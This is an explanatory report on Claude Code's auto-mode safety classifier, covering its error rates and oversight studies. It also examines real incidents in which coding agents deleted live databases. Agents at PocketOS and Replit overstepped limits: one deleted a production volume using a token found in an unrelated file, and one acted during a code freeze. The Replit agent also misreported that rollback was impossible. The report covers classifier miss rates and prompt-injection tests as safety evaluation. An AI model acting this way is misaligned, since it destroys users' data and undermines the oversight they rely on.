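The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. It does not see the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic left these out so that the agent could not argue for a bad action and hostile text could not reach the classifier directly. But this also removes useful context. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

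In the version Anthropic described at launch, a quick filter, tuned to err toward blocking, gives a yes or no answer on whether to block an action. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same information again with reasoning. A separate check scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything that looks like a prompt injection.

Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete those that match a pattern. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent then looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

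The table shows what normally happens if the user has not changed the settings.

| Default result | Examples |
|---|---|
| Runs without the classifier | Reading project files; editing most project files |
| Classifier allows | Installing packages the project already lists; ordinary pushes to the project's own repository |
| Classifier blocks unless the user specifically asks for the action | Forced pushes; releases to live systems; permanently destroying files that existed before the session |
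| Classifier blocks even if the user asks | Sending secrets to an outside destination |
| User decides | The first read outside the project folder, in an interactive session |

A general request does not lift a block. Anthropic says that "clean up the repo" does not authorize a forced push, but "force-push this branch" does. By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the repositories linked to it. Users and administrators can add rules and list other servers and storage they trust.

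### The published error rates

A classifier can let a dangerous action through (a miss) or stop a harmless one (a false alarm). Anthropic measured both kinds of error before and after the slower check.

| Test set | Origin | Quick filter alone | With slower check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Anthropic employees' real use of Claude Code | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 overeager actions | Real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
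| 1,000 attempts to send data out | Synthetic examples, many of them disguised | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The slower check cuts false alarms to about a twentieth but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those actions came from agents doing real work. But there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only dangerous actions that somebody noticed, and the classifier might catch unnoticed ones more or less often.

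In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it could take a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) as permission for a forced push. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to prevent this mistake, but found no change worth its side effects.

### What 1,000 actions would look like

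The table applies the published rates to a hypothetical 1,000 actions that reach the classifier, ten of them harmful and 990 harmless. It uses the complete classifier's 17% miss rate.

| Expected result | Quick filter alone | With slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Harmful actions stopped | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmless actions wrongly stopped | 84 | 4 |

With the slower check, the classifier would stop about 12 actions, about four of them harmless. Without it, the classifier would stop one more harmful action but also 80 more harmless ones. Users facing that many false alarms might well go back to bypass mode.

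Harmful actions are probably much rarer than one in 100. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions on the company's public API were judged irreversible, and even those include ordinary actions such as sending an email to a customer. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the same classifier would let through one harmful action in about every 5,900 actions, and roughly five out of every six blocks would be false alarms.

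The same example shows why a 93% approval rate is not a 93% miss rate. A perfect reviewer who saw these 1,000 actions would approve the 990 harmless ones, an approval rate of 99%. A user who approved 93% would refuse 70. People also refuse harmless actions, perhaps because they have changed their minds about the task, so those 70 might include all ten harmful actions or none. The miss rate could therefore be anything from zero to 100%. To measure it, researchers have to show people actions already known to be harmful.

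### A direct comparison with human reviewers

Anthropic published such a test in August. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the prompt did not run the command.

| Result | Commands, out of 1,053 |
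|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode blocked it | 137 |
| Only auto mode blocked it | 800 |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 |
| Neither blocked it | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so in this study, having a person review everything auto mode allowed would have added very little protection.

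Developers working on their own projects would probably catch more than these testers did. The testers had no customer data to lose, and they may have assumed that anything they were asked to approve in the study was safe. That could explain part of the difference, but auto mode blocked more than six times as many commands as the testers did. The study is good evidence that auto mode beats a person who clicks through prompts, but weaker evidence that it beats an engineer who knows the live database and reads every command that touches it.

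The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command. The two rates therefore come from different people, and those who went through 50 or more prompts may have worked less carefully from the start.

In the same post, Anthropic gives a newer approval rate of 97% for prompts and reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. It takes the difference as a sign that people think about plans but approve prompts without much thought. That is plausible, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject one only to ask for a small change.

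### Other evidence from the August update

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. Another model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates apply only to flagged sessions. Users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference.

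Apollo Research, working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of the successful attacks, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic studied.

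In an evaluation Anthropic paid for, Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% in bypass mode, however, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's automatic reviewer was associated with a much larger drop in the success rate, from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer, so the current rate may differ.

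The 17% miss rate comes from real overeager actions, the 11% from commands planted in a study and the 7% from deliberate attacks, so they don't show that auto mode improved steadily. Anthropic has improved the classifier since launch, for example by showing it whether a project contains unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it. The classifier also ran on Sonnet 4.6 when the 17% was measured, and the default is now Sonnet 5. Today's classifier may miss fewer overeager actions, but results from different tests can't show how many fewer.

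### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic studied how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the share had risen above 40%. Anthropic had not yet released auto mode, so these users did not have its classifier to check the actions they no longer reviewed.

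More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, stopping it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

Anthropic sees this as a change in how users oversee agents. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene at the right moment, and that requiring approval for every action could create work without making anyone safer.

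The Decoder points out that even experienced users did not intervene in more than 90% of turns. That is not necessarily careless, since most turns probably went well. A better reason for doubt is that most interruptions seem to have been about getting the work done properly. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists, although the list is incomplete.

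Anthropic offers other possible explanations for the trends. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people learning to change the settings. Users who reached 750 sessions had also chosen to keep using the product and may have been more comfortable with agents from the start.

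Users can sensibly watch and interrupt an agent instead of approving every step when they can reverse its work, but not when it is about to delete a database. The usage records do not separate these cases, so they cannot show whether experienced users remained careful about the actions that matter most. The survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* gives some reason to doubt that they did, because most respondents who reviewed code carefully still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

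### People with their own rules approved more overreach

Users could also decide in advance what an agent may do. In Yan's experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant. Those who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach (actions beyond what the user had asked for) than those using either of the other two methods.

| Result | Approve each action | Automated review | User's own rules |
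|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The difference between writing rules and approving each action was statistically reliable, but writing rules did not differ reliably from automated review after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

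People in the rules group set one rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. People had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically.

In this experiment, "never" would have been a better rule than "ask" for private information, because every attempt to read that information went beyond the task. Only ten of the 35 people chose "never". "Ask" may have felt like the cautious choice, and people had no way of knowing in advance that none of the attempts would be part of the task. A rule of "never" could also have blocked something they needed later.

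The automated reviewer, a version of Claude Sonnet 5, allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent ten to the user. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions, and people then approved 46% of them. Claude Code's classifier instead blocks an action itself and usually tells the agent to find another way, so the 53.9% in the table is weak evidence of how well auto mode would have done.

Some of these approvals may have been good decisions, because Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, even if the user welcomed it. Most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which carries little risk. Posting publicly that the user was away from home is more worrying, and people with their own rules approved it in 15 of 31 prompts.

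Developers might behave differently, especially with real money or data at stake. Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the original participants showed a similar pattern. People in all three groups, including the one that blocked the least, said they felt highly in control.

### What five commercial agents let users control

Products can also give users a misleading sense of control. Michael and Roesner tried five agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. They did not test Claude Code, but they name its auto mode as an example of an AI reviewer that users may have little or no control over.

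In the clearest example, Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for an email tool in the Claude chatbot, but Claude created a draft without asking them. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They could not turn this behavior off without blocking the tool completely. A draft is harmless, but a user who chooses "Needs approval" would reasonably expect Claude to ask first.

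Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer, asked for access to folders but offered no way to withdraw it within the same session. ChatGPT's agent mode worked in a remote browser and provided no permission settings for it. Agent mode opened Gmail without permission, although ordinary ChatGPT needed it.

OpenAI was more open about the automatic reviewer in Codex. Users could turn it on or off, but only for all tools at once. Someone who trusted the reviewer with web searches but not with a company database could not turn it on for web searches alone.

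In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans, so some of what Michael and Roesner saw may be out of date. But their broader concern, that the name of a setting may not tell users when software will decide for them, still applies.

### What "auto" can reasonably mean to a user

"Auto" means that software will make most of the approval decisions. The classifier doesn't review most edits inside the project, and the user may still see prompts. Nobody appears to have asked users what they think "auto" covers, so it is unclear how many expect more protection than they get.

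The 17% is the classifier's miss rate when an agent attempts an overeager action like those in Anthropic's test, not the chance that a session ends in damage. That chance also depends on what the agent can reach and on how often the model attempts something harmful, which the tests in its system card try to measure. If an agent sends 1,000 actions a day to the classifier and one in 10,000 is harmful, then at a 17% miss rate a harmful action would get through about once every two months.

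The published rates support different choices for different users. Someone who has been running an agent in bypass mode will almost certainly be safer with auto mode. Anthropic acknowledges that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching is "arguably a regression", and its August post still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A developer can use auto mode for ordinary repairs and add an ask rule for releases. For anything the agent should never do, a deny rule is safer than relying on the classifier, because it applies in every mode and does not depend on a model's judgment of what the user meant.

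## A deleted production database at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to destroy the backups too, although the hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and its founder believed he was using the best model on sale.

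### From a routine task to a deleted database

Most of the details come from PocketOS and Railway, which both have an interest in who gets the blame. PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X about 30 hours after the deletion, after contacting lawyers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied within days in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

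According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software, when it found that some credentials did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. To do this, it searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage the web addresses of PocketOS's services. The agent used it to send Railway a single deletion command, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the live database, without asking for confirmation.

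The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes a 30-hour outage, but the "30+ hours" in Crane's post is the time since the deletion. By then, his customers were working again from a three-month-old backup, with large gaps in their records. On April 27, three days after the deletion, he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab also says PocketOS got everything back.

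### An unknown setting and an unreliable confession

Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. According to Cursor's October 2025 documentation, any terminal command needs the user's approval by default, and the deletion was a terminal command. Either someone approved it, someone had changed the settings to let it run without approval, or Cursor's protection failed. A failure is possible, since Crane cites a Cursor employee's admission of a serious bug in another protection in December 2025. Without knowing which happened, we cannot say how much of the blame belongs to Cursor.

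Even a user who read every approval prompt would probably not have seen the agent find the token, because Cursor lets the agent read files without approval by default. The only prompt might have been for the deletion command, which identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers and did not show that it held live customer data.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and had violated every principle it was given. Futurism notes that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems produce such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and may tell users what they want to hear. The reply is therefore weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume.

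The agent's statement is better evidence of its instructions, because Crane says the rules it quoted were consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules. One of the quoted rules forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a Git command, so the agent broke the spirit of that rule but not its wording. Software that enforced the rule as written would have allowed the deletion.

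### What Crane relied on

"We were running the best model the industry sells," Crane wrote. He had also chosen a heavily marketed coding tool and written explicit safety rules, which he considered "exactly what these vendors tell developers to do". He does not mention Anthropic's system card or any pre-release test. He states his trust in the model's quality, but it would be an inference to say he believed Anthropic had ruled out this kind of mistake.

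Anthropic had warned about this behavior in the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, where it reported that the model was at times "overly agentic" in coding, "taking risky actions without first seeking user permission". In the same paragraph, Anthropic called the model's overall safety profile "very good" and said that none of the issues reached a concerning level, so a developer could have read the paragraph as either a warning or a reassurance.

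A more specific warning came before the incident, in an article in The American Bazaar. It reported that in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes found and used other users' access tokens, including one for GitHub. This is very close to what happened at PocketOS.

Later tests suggest the problem was not an isolated event. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Opus 4.6 behaved destructively in 40% to 48% of certain Claude Code tests, compared with 18% to 25% for Mythos Preview. The testers had written part of the model's output in advance, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. Anthropic may also have published the results too late for Crane to see them.

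The table compares Crane's apparent expectations with what the companies disclosed. He states some of them outright, while others are inferred from his complaints.

| Expectation | Where it came from | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| A top model would be a safe choice | Marketing and the model's reputation | Anthropic had warned of risky actions without permission |
| Cursor would stop destructive actions | Documentation, according to Crane | Cursor required approval by default, but users could turn it off |
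| The agent would follow written rules | Vendors' general advice, according to Crane | Cursor called rules "suggestions, not guarantees" in a May 2026 version of its documentation |
| A token made for web addresses could do nothing else | Neither marketing nor documentation | Railway's setup process gave no warning, according to Crane |
| Backups would survive the deletion | Marketing | Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deleted them |

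Crane's strongest complaint about Cursor concerns a passage he attributes to its documentation. The passage says that "Destructive Guardrails" can stop actions that would damage live systems. That phrase does not appear in the May 2026 versions of Cursor's *Agent Security* or *LLM Safety and Controls*. As Crane quotes it, the passage says that the guardrails "can" stop such actions, which may mean users have to set them up. Cursor's *Hooks*, for example, explains how users can add small programs that check commands and block dangerous ones. By default, if such a program crashes, the command still runs.

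In *LLM Safety and Controls*, Cursor also says it works with model makers to ensure that models meet safety standards before users get them. This could encourage too much trust in pre-release checks, since someone who stopped reading there could easily conclude that Cursor had checked for accidents like this one. Cursor then warns that the makers' safety systems "are not security boundaries" and that customers need their own controls.

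Crane says that Jake Cooper, chief executive of the hosting company Railway, responded to news of the deletion with "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." (Evals are tests of an AI system's behavior.) Cooper did not say which tests he meant. Abdelwahab describes tests of Railway's own agent, but PocketOS was using Cursor's agent, which sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface. If Cooper meant the tests Abdelwahab describes, he wrongly assumed that tests of one product covered another.

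### Five causes and who controlled them

The agent's behavior and the weak protections around it both contributed to the loss at PocketOS. An O'Reilly article argues that AI amplified existing problems there and did not cause the loss. This is partly right, since a faulty script using the same token could have deleted the same volume just as quickly. But an ordinary script would not have responded to a problem by looking for a token in an unrelated file.

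| Cause | Who could have changed it | Could a pre-release check have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose to delete a volume | Anthropic | Yes, and Anthropic's tests had found similar behavior |
| The harness ran the command | Cursor, and PocketOS through its settings | Yes, for the settings Cursor tested |
| The token could delete volumes | Railway and PocketOS | Not by testing the agent alone |
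| The deletion took effect immediately | Railway | Only if Railway tested its own service |
| Backups depended on the deleted volume | Railway and PocketOS | Not by testing the agent alone |

A pre-release test could give the model a task with mismatched credentials, leave a powerful token in another file, and see whether the model uses it. Anthropic now runs a similar test with a deliberately weakened sandbox. But finding risky behavior does not remove it. Anthropic found risky actions in Opus 4.6, judged them acceptable and released the model. A destructive action score like OpenAI's would have measured the model's general tendency to take destructive actions, but not what it could access at PocketOS.

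Cursor, which made the harness, was in a better position than Anthropic to test whether its agent would stop before deleting a volume, because a model can behave differently in another product. Cursor's two security pages describe controls but give no results from such a test. If Crane had switched approval off, a good result from a test with it switched on would have been of little use to him.

Crane says that every Railway token had full permissions and that customers had been asking for more limited ones for years. Abdelwahab disputes this, saying that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment. He admits that the setup process did not make the choice clear and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job needed.

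Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab describes limits on where these tokens work, but Crane needed a limit on what his token could do. If the web addresses belonged to the live service, a token restricted to that service might still have been able to delete its database. PocketOS could have kept the token somewhere the agent could not read, but Crane says he would never have stored it if he had known what it could do.

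Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately, and only Railway could change that. Someone who knew only the dashboard might reasonably have expected the same protection everywhere.

Railway's *Backups* lists "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" as a known limitation, and this warning was already there when Crane wrote his post. He could have kept another copy with a different company, which would have protected him against mistakes by Railway as well as by the agent. Abdelwahab says instead that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. He adds that Railway keeps separate copies off-site for disasters such as hardware failure, but he does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

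Legal responsibility may be divided differently. Schneider's *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (2025) reports that Cursor's terms of service have made users bear all risks of relying on AI suggestions since June 2025. Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* describes responsibility as shared, with Cursor securing the platform and customers deciding how to configure it. Regardless of how these documents divide responsibility, customers could not add a waiting period to Railway's deletions.

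### What changed afterward

Railway made the simplest repair within a week. According to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), volume deletions through the programming interface can now also be undone for 48 hours. Abdelwahab says the company now delays deleting backups too, and will review how it explains tokens. Had the delay been in place on April 24, Crane could probably have restored the database that afternoon, since he noticed the loss within minutes. It would not help a company that lost a volume on Friday evening and noticed on Monday morning.

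The delay also covers only the deletion of whole volumes. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, a later customer had erased data inside a database but not the volume itself. Someone replied that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. The customer pointed to the off-site copies Railway had described after the PocketOS incident and asked for its engineers to look into the case. Other customers would be unwise to count on a recovery like Crane's.

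Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was restored. Cursor has since changed its default, and by August 2026 one of its pages described automatic review as the default from version 3.6. Nothing indicates that the PocketOS incident led to the change. The same page still said that Cursor asks for approval before any terminal command by default, so a user who read only that sentence might expect a prompt that never appears.

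### The Replit deletion of July 2025

A similar loss had been widely publicized nine months earlier. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts its customers' software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes, and after Lemkin had told it not to proceed without human approval.

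In both cases, the agent deleted data despite written instructions that should have discouraged it, and its later apology made headlines. Replit's agent described itself as panicking. Both losses were less permanent than they first seemed. Lemkin recovered his data with Replit's rollback function after the agent had wrongly told him this was impossible.

Replit supplied both the agent and the database, so it could fix more of the problem itself. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. Separation alone would not have protected PocketOS, which already had a staging environment, because its agent used a token that also worked on the live system.

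### How often this happens

Reports of similar accidents have continued. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a loss involving a newer model. These cases show that the problem continued after Opus 4.6, but not whether it has become more or less common, because journalists rarely write about agents that work without incident and companies that lose data may prefer not to disclose it.

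The PocketOS case is well known because Crane wrote about it publicly and in detail. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists three news reports of it, but they all cover the same deletion and so count as one case. We also can't assume that other developers shared Crane's expectations. He described them after a disaster, when he had good reason to emphasize what the vendors had led him to believe, and many Cursor users may never have trusted written rules to protect a live database.

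Estimating how often such losses happen would require knowing how many sessions gave an agent access to live data and how many of those ended in a loss. Railway now delays deletions made through its programming interface, so it may be able to provide part of the answer by counting the deletions that customers reverse within 48 hours. That count would include mistakes by people and ordinary scripts, but also accidents that nobody posts about.
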